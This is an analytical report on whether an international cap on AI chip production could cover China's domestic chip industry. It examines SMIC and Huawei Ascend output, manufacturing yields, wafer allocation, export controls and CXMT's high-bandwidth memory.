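# Bringing China's domestic chip industry under an AI chip production cap

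## What is an AI chip production cap, and why does China's chip industry matter to it?

An AI chip production cap limits the number of AI chips, or the total computing power of new AI chips, that the world's factories may make in a year. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs. Caps come up in proposals to pause the development of the most advanced AI. A pause usually limits training, the long computation that produces a new model, but factories would keep making chips, and the stockpile could be used when the pause ended or broke down. Some proposals would therefore limit chip output too, but a limit works only on the factories it covers. Most AI chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea and depend on American, Dutch and Japanese machines, so a few friendly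 governments could cap them. China is building its own supply chain, and no foreign government can order its factories to stop, so it is an open question whether a cap could cover them.

### Why limit chips as well as training

The pile-up is being debated because of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and put off superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. In that plan, the two governments hold back software progress from about 2030 while data centres keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group that otherwise sympathises with the plan, works out what follows if the deal then collapses. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion",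 in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster, about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033 and 625 times faster in 2040. If it would have taken a year without that growth, it would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Forethought's alternative is to ban making AI chips and building chip factories, and to let AI improve slowly through better software. It is far from sure that this is the better route. Growth through more hardware is probably safer in one respect, because large models can reason in text that people can understand, while more efficient ones may reason in internal codes that nobody can read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought still leans towards limiting chips first because that choice is easier to undo. A government can allow more chips later, but few owners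 would agree to destroy data centres and factories that already exist.

A cap would also have more effect now than two years ago. In 2024 and 2025, the most common obstacle to building more computing power was electricity for data centres. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that the tightest limit is shifting to chip production.

Few plans for an international agreement on AI include a production cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans and found caps in only two. The first, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would permit yearly limits on chip output. The second, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes production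 quotas and licences modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly quotas for controlled medicines and OPEC's oil quotas.

### From design to server

Making an AI chip starts with a design. Engineers at Nvidia, or at Huawei for its Ascend AI chips, lay out the circuits using electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which is American. They then send the design files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs.

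The foundry turns the design files into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It builds up the circuits in dozens of layers on a wafer, a thin silicon disc. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer, another prints a pattern on it with light, and a third etches away the exposed material, while inspection machines check for faults. The printing step, lithography, largely determines how fine the circuits can be. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC, the Shanghai foundry that makes Ascend dies, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It can still reach the 7-nanometre class, several years behind the leading edge, by printing the finest layers in several passes, but each extra pass takes machine time and may spoil the wafer. According to Scher and colleagues, the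 Taiwanese foundry TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic dies. TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips on a five-nanometre process that perhaps two or three plants can run.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a logic die wastes most of its speed if it has to wait for data. HBM makers stack ordinary memory chips and wire them together vertically. In the next stage, packaging, a factory mounts the stacks and the logic die side by side on a shared base, close enough for thousands of short connections. Once the finished AI chips are tested, assemblers put groups of them on boards and build the boards into servers, with cooling and fast network links. Huawei relies heavily on this last stage, linking large numbers of its chips to make up for the weakness of each one.

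The main firms at each stage are these:

| Stage | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Packaging | TSMC | Domestic packaging firms |
| Servers | Nvidia and its contract manufacturers | Huawei |
| Tools: lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE |
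| Tools: coating, etching and others | Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier |

The right-hand column is less settled than the left. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that Huawei is building factories and working with SMIC on manufacturing processes, so the division between designer and foundry is becoming less clear. CXMT leads China's effort to make HBM but is new to the technology. SMEE's lithography machines are much less advanced than ASML's, while Naura and AMEC already compete in coating and etching. SiCarrier, a younger toolmaker with ties to Huawei, is trying to make several kinds of machine at once.

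People who think a cap is feasible rely on the left-hand column. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that in the worst case governments could halt the production of new AI chips altogether, because so few factories, memory makers and lithography suppliers exist. They name TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and ASML, none of them Chinese. Scher and colleagues make the same argument but add that China has an "emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips". Al Ramiah and colleagues list the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of governments that might hand out quotas. These arguments show that a cap is practicable for the supply chain that the United States and its partners already influence. Koopmanschap and Barten also judge that nobody could build an illicit factory in secret today, which is probably right. But SMIC's plants are not secret,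 and the Chinese government can openly refuse to cap their output.

### What exactly to limit

"Cap" can mean several kinds of limit, which would affect China differently. The simplest is a ceiling on yearly output. Scher and colleagues have in mind one high enough to allow for replacing ageing chips and for modest growth.

A freeze is stricter because either output may not rise above its present level or new production stops altogether. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call the second version a Chip Production Moratorium. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without rules on existing chips or research, if it came soon enough. Its appeal is that rival states need only check that no new chips are being made, which they can do from outside using satellites and a plant's electricity use. To confirm how many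 chips a plant makes, inspectors need to enter it.

Freezing chip output at its present level after years of growth would still let the installed stock, meaning all the chips already made and working, keep growing, because more chips would be delivered each year than retired. Suppose, with invented figures, that factories made 1, 2, 4 and 8 million chips in four successive years and that a chip lasts four years. The installed stock is then 15 million. If output stays at 8 million a year, the stock will climb to 32 million before it levels off. Holding the stock at 15 million would mean cutting output to an average of 3.75 million a year, less than half the current rate. Owners might also run their chips for longer if new ones were scarce, which would make the stock grow further.

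One could instead cap the total stock of AI chips, which is closer to what a pause is meant to control, but inspectors would then have to find the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had identified the data centres holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Intelligence agencies could find more. Scher and colleagues think such agencies could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, but that finding smaller ones would take the powers of the local authorities, which in China means the Chinese state.

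A ban on better chips limits the performance of each chip but not the number made. The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a similar rule for trade, urging the Commerce Department to adopt a rolling limit on the quality of chips sold to China, tied to what China can make at home. A ban like this on factories would encourage manufacturers to make more of the permitted chips, just as a limit on numbers alone would encourage them to make each chip more powerful.

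Counting computing power closes both gaps, but negotiators need a common unit to do it. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. A cluster would need at least 27 Ascend 910Cs (27 × 0.6 = 16.2 H100-equivalents) to exceed that threshold.

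The conversion rate is open to dispute. Nvidia's later H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but moves data to and from memory faster, so a rate based only on arithmetic would treat the two as about equal. The gap between American and Chinese chips is also wide enough that the choice between counting chips and counting H100-equivalents would decide which country gains. Feith (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Equal limits on the number of chips would therefore allow the American side several times the computing power, while equal limits in H100-equivalents would let Chinese factories make several chips for every Nvidia chip, if they had the capacity.

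### Export controls since October 2022

China's chip industry is already subject to foreign limits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, including the H100, and of the tools to make them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the later changes, many of which closed gaps in these rules. Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links between chips, and in 2023 Commerce changed its thresholds to cover them. Washington also negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules on chipmaking tools with its own. In 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging tools to its controls. It also extended the rules to foreign products made with American technology, which covered South Korean memory makers operating in China.

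US policy has been less steady since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to stop China from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries. The Trump administration repealed it that May. Brookings explains that the tighter rules rested on the belief that delaying China by a few years would let American firms reach superintelligence first. By August 2025 Nvidia had approval to sell China its H20, a cut-down chip, with the US government taking 15 percent of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case sales of the much stronger H200. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the rule also aims to keep such sales from using up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American customers. In March 2026 the Commerce Department dropped a draft rule on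 AI chip exports worldwide, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). A month later a House committee advanced a batch of new export-control bills. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) judged that this effort could not on its own stop China from developing advanced AI.

Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish export controls, which govern which buyers may have chips, from production controls, which govern how many chips exist. So none of these US measures is a production cap. When Washington blocks a sale to a Chinese firm, the chip goes to another buyer and the world's total does not change. The controls on chipmaking tools are closer to a cap because they slow Chinese factories, but they apply only to China and leave TSMC free to expand. China never agreed to any of these controls. *The Window Before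 the Workarounds*, an essay from China Focus at the University of California San Diego, describes how China's leaders saw a choice between indefinite American dominance and self-sufficiency, and chose self-sufficiency.

For a cap to work worldwide, either China must accept a limit on its own factories and let outsiders check it, or the other chipmaking countries must cut those factories off from machines, parts and software so thoroughly that they cannot grow. Export controls have achieved neither. They have had gaps, and some of the Chinese firms that the United States blacklisted in September 2025 were accused of passing restricted tools to SMIC. China can also push back. In 2025 the US Commerce Department required makers of chip-design software to get licences to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies.

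## How many AI chips can SMIC and Huawei make?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, equal on paper to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that year, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing power at about 80 percent, so all Chinese designers together will add roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. But SMIC's factories could make several times as many AI dies as they do now, and China plans to build many more factories.

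### Printing fine lines without EUV

DUV machines print with 193-nanometre light, and EUV machines with 13.5-nanometre light. In one exposure, a DUV machine can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre, but the finest wiring in a 7-nanometre-class chip needs a spacing of about 40. SMIC therefore splits the pattern. It can print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the missing lines in the gaps. It can also print temporary lines, coat their sides with a thin film and strip the lines away, which leaves two narrow walls where each line stood. Doing this twice turns one line into four.

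Each extra exposure adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and the new pattern must align with the old one to within a few nanometres, or the chips fail. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* ("Huawei 43%, Cambricon 11%"), a July 2026 commentary on how SMIC allocates its capacity, estimates that a wafer takes two to three times as long to make at SMIC as at TSMC and costs 40 to 50 percent more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a similar ratio from JP Morgan, with an Ascend chip taking about eight months from wafer start to completion, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. An Ascend that Huawei finishes in December 2026 therefore began as a wafer around April, when SMIC had less capacity than it has now.

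Repeated exposures cannot fully close the gap in transistor density with TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only 20 percent denser and TSMC's density to remain about twice SMIC's through 2030.

### Why reported yields disagree

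Published figures for SMIC's yield range from 20 percent to more than 50 percent. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports the lower one, from the Washington think tank CSIS, as the share of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips that work fully. TMTPost says that SMIC's yield passed 50 percent in 2025. Both could be right, because yield depends on the size of the die. Defects scatter over a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. The simplest model is

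yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI works through an example. If a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent, an 800-square-millimetre die from the same factory would have a yield of 12 percent. Those numbers imply about 0.26 defects per square centimetre.

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, the model gives each die a yield of 18 percent, close to the CSIS figure. A die would have to be about 270 square millimetres to reach a 50 percent yield. For the Ascend 950, its main AI chip in 2026, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres each. This roughly doubles the modelled yield to 35 percent, which Epoch AI thinks is probably why Huawei made the change. The 70 percent starting point is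 an assumption, though, and a factory can also switch off the damaged parts of some faulty dies and sell them as slower chips.

### How many wafers, and who gets them

SMIC's factories are nearly full. 中财网's *中芯国际产能满载叠加汽车AI需求崛起* (2026), a note on the company's third-quarter results, reports that SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity of 1.11 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. That capacity covers every process and equals about 490,000 12-inch wafers a month, the size SMIC uses for advanced chips. Only a small part of it is 7-nanometre-class.

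Estimates of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below vary widely. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TMTPost gives a target of 70,000 for the end of 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the newspaper Nikkei, whose sources put China's current output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers below 20,000 a month. Nikkei was describing output in February, while SemiAnalysis was forecasting capacity, which may explain part of the difference. Tom's Hardware gives 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month for 2026, but that covers everything at 22 nanometres and below, which would leave less for the 7-nanometre class. Around 60,000 is a reasonable working figure for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2026,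 but the true number could be half that.

Other factories will add capacity. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is expected to reach several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is adding two plants of its own, which Tom's Hardware says could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines do today. Nikkei's sources say China aims to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, with a more ambitious goal of adding another 500,000 by 2030.

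About 15 Chinese chip designers compete for SMIC's advanced wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call the shortage of these wafers a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. TMTPost says that Huawei has a five-year contract for 43 percent of SMIC's capacity on N+2, the 7-nanometre process that came before N+3, or 15,000 wafers a month. Cambricon has 9 to 11 percent, or 3,000 to 4,000 wafers a month, and Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, has 5 to 8 percent. Smaller designers such as Biren and Moore Threads share the rest. TMTPost estimates that Chinese buyers want 4.2 million AI chips a year and that SMIC can supply 2.6 million.

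These shares are uncertain because they come from one commentator who gives no source for them. They also do not fit the 70,000-wafer target, since 15,000 is 43 percent of 35,000 but only 21 percent of 70,000. The percentages may refer to average capacity during a year in which SMIC was still expanding. TMTPost is more persuasive on how SMIC chooses its customers. Huawei's engineers have worked beside SMIC's production line for three years and supplied most of the test data that raised its yield. Cambricon's wafers come from a SMIC plant in Beijing whose shareholders include the city's state-owned funds. If the commentary is right, national priorities and local governments already influence who gets wafers, which is a form of rationing, though one meant to increase AI chip output.

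### From wafers to computing power

A rough calculation of what Huawei's share of the wafers could produce uses 15,000 wafers a month and assumes they all become Ascend 950 dies.

1. Over a year, 15,000 wafers a month comes to 180,000 wafers.
2. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing by 400 gives 177 dies, but a round wafer wastes space at its edge, so the real number is about 140. The year's wafers therefore hold 25.2 million dies.
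3. At a yield of 35 percent, 8.8 million of them work.
4. Each chip needs two dies, which is enough for 4.4 million chips.
5. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Ascend chips survive packaging, which leaves 3.5 million.
6. An Ascend 950 does half as much arithmetic as an H100, so the year's output is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Yield and allocation each change the result in direct proportion. Doubling either one doubles the output, as the table shows in millions of H100-equivalents a year:

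| Wafers a month for Ascend | 20% yield | 35% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 15,000 (Huawei's reported share) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 60,000 (about all of SMIC's advanced capacity) | 4.0 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| 100,000 (the national aim) | 6.7 | 11.8 | 16.8 |

Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are a minimum for the rest of the world, since Google, AMD and others also make AI chips. With its reported share of SMIC's wafers, Huawei could make about 8 percent as much as Nvidia at the middle yield. If SMIC made only Ascend dies, that would rise to about 30 percent, or about half at 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei could reach these levels only if it had enough memory to go with the dies.

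Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is only half of the 1.8 million in the worked example. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which both Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis consider the main one. Another may be Huawei's phones. According to TMTPost, SMIC makes all of Huawei's phone and server processors as well as its Ascends, so the 15,000 wafers a month probably have to cover them too. A 12-inch wafer holds about 460 of the phone processors in Epoch AI's example, of which about 320 would work, so making ten million phones a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month. If Huawei sold 40 million phones a year with such processors, they would use more than 10,000 of its 15,000 wafers. That would leave close to the 4,500 or so a month that Huawei needs for its 2026 output of Ascend 950s.

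Huawei could therefore make more AI chips without a new factory by making fewer phones. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2025 that this would do China little harm, because Xiaomi and Oppo, two other Chinese phone makers, can still have their processors made at TSMC. SMIC had given Ascend only a small part of its capacity because small phone dies yield better and earn more.

### Huawei's output in 2026

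Epoch AI estimated 1.5 million chips by adding up the memory Huawei could get for each version of the Ascend, since each uses a different kind. Half of the chips, 750,000, are Ascend 950PRs, which use low-power memory of the kind found in phones. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, for which Huawei has foreign memory left from a stockpile and from smuggling. The other 320,000 are 950DTs, which need faster memory. Chinese suppliers can provide enough for 240,000 of them, and Epoch AI's very uncertain estimate of smuggled memory covers the remaining 80,000.

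The figure for the 950PR matches what Huawei told its suppliers and customers. In March, the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) cited two insiders who said Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of the chips in 2026. Huawei had sent out samples in January and planned to start full shipments in the second half of the year. Customers including ByteDance were more interested than before, partly because the chip works better with software written for Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

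The other Chinese designers are smaller than Huawei, and foreign factories made part of their recent output. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives shipments for 2025: 812,000 from Huawei, 265,000 from T-Head, 116,000 each from Cambricon and Kunlunxin (a chip company started by the search firm Baidu), and fewer than 100,000 from each of the rest. The market research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026, but some designers need new manufacturers to increase their shipments. TMTPost reports that Kunlunxin, which relied mainly on Samsung, is moving to SMIC, and that T-Head has moved orders there from TSMC. Both therefore compete with Huawei and Cambricon for SMIC's wafers.

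### The dispute over 200,000 chips

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and internal US government estimates gave the same figure for Huawei's capacity to make its Ascend chips. Analysts who also counted dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC projected 700,000 or more Ascends. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note from a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, attributed much of the gap to those dies. American rules forbid TSMC to make advanced chips for Huawei, but two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, had ordered the dies on Huawei's behalf.

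TSMC's dies alone could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, with some left over. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo in 2024, and SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in all. SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those shipments therefore used fewer than 800,000 dies in 2024 and about 1.5 million in 2025.

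So Huawei's 2025 sales are weak evidence of how many chips SMIC can make. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers in a 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire raised the possibility that SMIC had made few or none of the 910C's dies. SemiAnalysis thought that SMIC was making them in quantity, but that many would go unfinished for lack of memory. Huawei's 2025 sales total is consistent with both accounts.

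The forecasts can now be compared with what happened:

| Ascend chips | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (June 2025) | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | – |
| SemiAnalysis (September 2025) | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| McGuire, middle case (December 2025) | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case (December 2025) | 800,000 | 2 million |
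| Latest estimates | 800,000–812,000 | 1.5 million |

If the Commerce Department meant all the chips Huawei would finish, its estimate was wrong by a factor of four, though it may have been much closer for what China could make without foreign dies. McGuire offered 800,000 as a generous upper case, describing it as double the highest public estimates, and it proved almost exactly right. SemiAnalysis had the right total for 2025 but expected production to fall in 2026 because foreign memory would run out. Its estimate of how many chips Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support was close to Epoch AI's 240,000. Huawei avoided the fall by using up the rest of its stockpile and by designing the 950PR around slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had considered and dismissed as unsuitable for leading AI models.

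Several other forecasts went wrong because they treated one stage of production as the whole process. Wccftech combined CSIS's 20 percent yield with 50,000 wafers a month, SMIC's reported target for the end of 2025, and got 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month. That is nearly 5 million chips a year, six times what Huawei shipped in 2025, and it assumes that SMIC gives every advanced wafer to Huawei and that memory is unlimited. Bloomberg reported, in a story Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI expects 430,000, since most of the growth has come from the newer 950.

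### The roadmap that Huawei brought forward

Huawei announced at its annual conference in September 2026 that the next Ascend chips would arrive early. The Ascend 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Each Ascend generation has a PR version, which has more modest memory and handles the stage at which a model reads a prompt, and a DT version, which has faster memory and is better for training models and writing out answers. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the 960DT is three quarters ahead of schedule and that Huawei now plans a new generation every year. The Ascend 970 follows in late 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

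Launching the 960 earlier will not necessarily mean more computing power. Huawei plans to double performance with the 960 and again with the 970, but SMIC will make the 960 with the same N+3 process as the 950. Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain must come from larger dies, more dies in each chip, or both. A 960 with twice the silicon of a 950 would use twice as much wafer area, and larger dies have lower yields. The same wafers would then produce about half as many chips, each about twice as powerful, so the total in H100-equivalents would hardly change. But if a cap counted chips, Huawei could double its computing power within the same quota by switching from the 950 to the 960, provided it had enough wafers and memory.

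SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, as saying that Huawei's capacity cannot meet demand even within China. Huawei also cut the size of its planned 960 "supernode", a system that links many chips to work on one task, from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts whom SETN cites see the cut as a sign that both chips and memory are in short supply.

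There is no firm figure for Huawei's output in 2027. McGuire assumed 2 million Ascends in a middle case and 4 million in a high one, but he chose those numbers to test whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia, not to describe Huawei's plans. SMIC does not expect shortages to ease soon, and sees strong demand from an industry still at an early stage (Pan and Baptista 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, cited an industry expectation of a severe capacity crunch in 2027, lasting until at least the middle of 2028 (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). TMTPost estimates that a new production line takes three to five years to equip, adjust and bring to a good yield.

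### The gap with Nvidia

Each Ascend is also much weaker than the chips that Nvidia sells outside China. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in running AI models. That is almost seven times the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion. Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its next generation, and McGuire independently projected 17. Both projections are based on Huawei's old schedule. If the 960DT arrives early and has twice the arithmetic power of the 950, as Huawei promises in its roadmap, the ratio would be closer to nine. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

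The Ascend's lower price narrows the gap somewhat. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but has no more memory bandwidth per dollar. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would ignore memory bandwidth and so undervalue an Ascend for work that depends mostly on it.

In other respects, H100-equivalents overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C equals about 0.8 of an H100 on paper, while DeepSeek's researchers put it at 0.6 in use. Software accounts for much of the difference. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The software has improved since then, and in April 2026 DeepSeek released a version of its V4 model optimised for Ascend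 chips. V4 runs well on them, but training a large model on them is harder than running one.

Huawei links many more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Tom's Hardware reports that CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much electricity as the Nvidia system. Huawei's next design joins 8,192 chips, too many to give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

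Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of 5-nanometre-class circuits could hold as many transistors per square millimetre as a single layer from a much more advanced process. Huawei's first stacked phone processor, in 2026, is 54 percent denser than the previous one, but its first stacked Ascend AI chip is not due until 2030. Yield is again the difficulty, because a stack works only if both dies do. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks of two phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of the stacks of two 800-square-millimetre AI dies would.

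## Does memory hold back Chinese AI chip output?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Chinese AI chip output more than logic dies do in 2026, and probably will in 2027. By 2028, the two may be about equally limiting if CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can raise its yield. Beijing also seems to see memory as the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis points out that in the 2025 trade talks, China asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

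### Why AI chips need stacked memory

A language model writes its answer roughly a word at a time, and for each word the chip has to read much of the model from memory. The two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 share the same logic dies, but the 950DT can read 4 terabytes a second and the 950PR only 1.6. If each word requires the chip to read 100 gigabytes, the 950DT could do this 40 times a second and the 950PR 16 times, and faster logic dies would not help either of them. Chips usually serve many users with each read, but memory still limits their speed. Processing a prompt takes much more arithmetic per byte read, so slow memory matters less there.

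Engineers call this problem the "memory wall". Memory makers created HBM to get past it, as ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains. HBM's advantage is that it has many more data connections. Each connection in CXMT's best phone memory moves up to 10.7 billion bits a second, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). In HBM3E, the generation that most leading AI chips now use, each moves up to 9.6 billion. But a typical phone memory chip has 64 data connections and an HBM3E stack has 1,024, so the stack delivers about 1.2 terabytes a second, 14 times as much as the phone chip.

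### How stacking multiplies losses

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. A factory prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches thousands of tiny holes through the silicon and fills them with copper so that signals can pass straight up and down. It then grinds the wafer thinner than a human hair, cuts it into dies, and stacks and bonds eight or twelve of them on a base die, which passes data to and from the processor.

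One bad die or one bad bond can ruin a whole stack. If only 30 percent of the dies worked and the factory stacked them without testing, the chance of getting eight good ones would be about 1 in 15,000. Manufacturers therefore test the dies first and stack only those that pass. The losses at the two stages still multiply:

overall yield = share of dies that work × share of stacks that survive assembly

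A yield of 30 percent at the wafer stage and 70 percent at stacking gives an overall yield of 21 percent (0.30 × 0.70). That is near the bottom of the 20 to 30 percent range that two insiders gave for CXMT in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). They put the yield at South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader, at about 70 percent.

Taller stacks are harder to make. A stacking yield of 70 percent over eight layers means each layer succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to 18 percent. Each failure would also waste twelve dies that had already passed their tests, instead of eight.

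### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT has moved quickly from samples to production. Potkin and Baptista's *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets* reported that it made its first HBM samples in 2024 with the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics. Its next generation, HBM3, then slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making small quantities of HBM3E in "risk production", a trial run before a manufacturer has settled its process. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors.

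In October, the insiders who spoke to Reuters expected limited production within two months, despite poor yields. Chinese chip designers were so short of memory that CXMT could sell expensive stacks. One insider said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT had also sent customers an updated version with changes meant to improve yield.

CXMT began volume production of HBM in November, according to a Morgan Stanley report of 5 December. The bank estimated the yield at about 40 percent, with a target of 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027 (林 2026, *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*, a Taiwanese news report). On 3 December, the Japanese bank Nomura put CXMT's yield after final testing at about 25 percent. The banks may have measured at different stages. If 40 percent of the dies worked and about 60 percent of the stacks then passed assembly and testing,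 the overall yield would be 24 percent. Nomura's figure is safer for estimating how many usable stacks CXMT can deliver.

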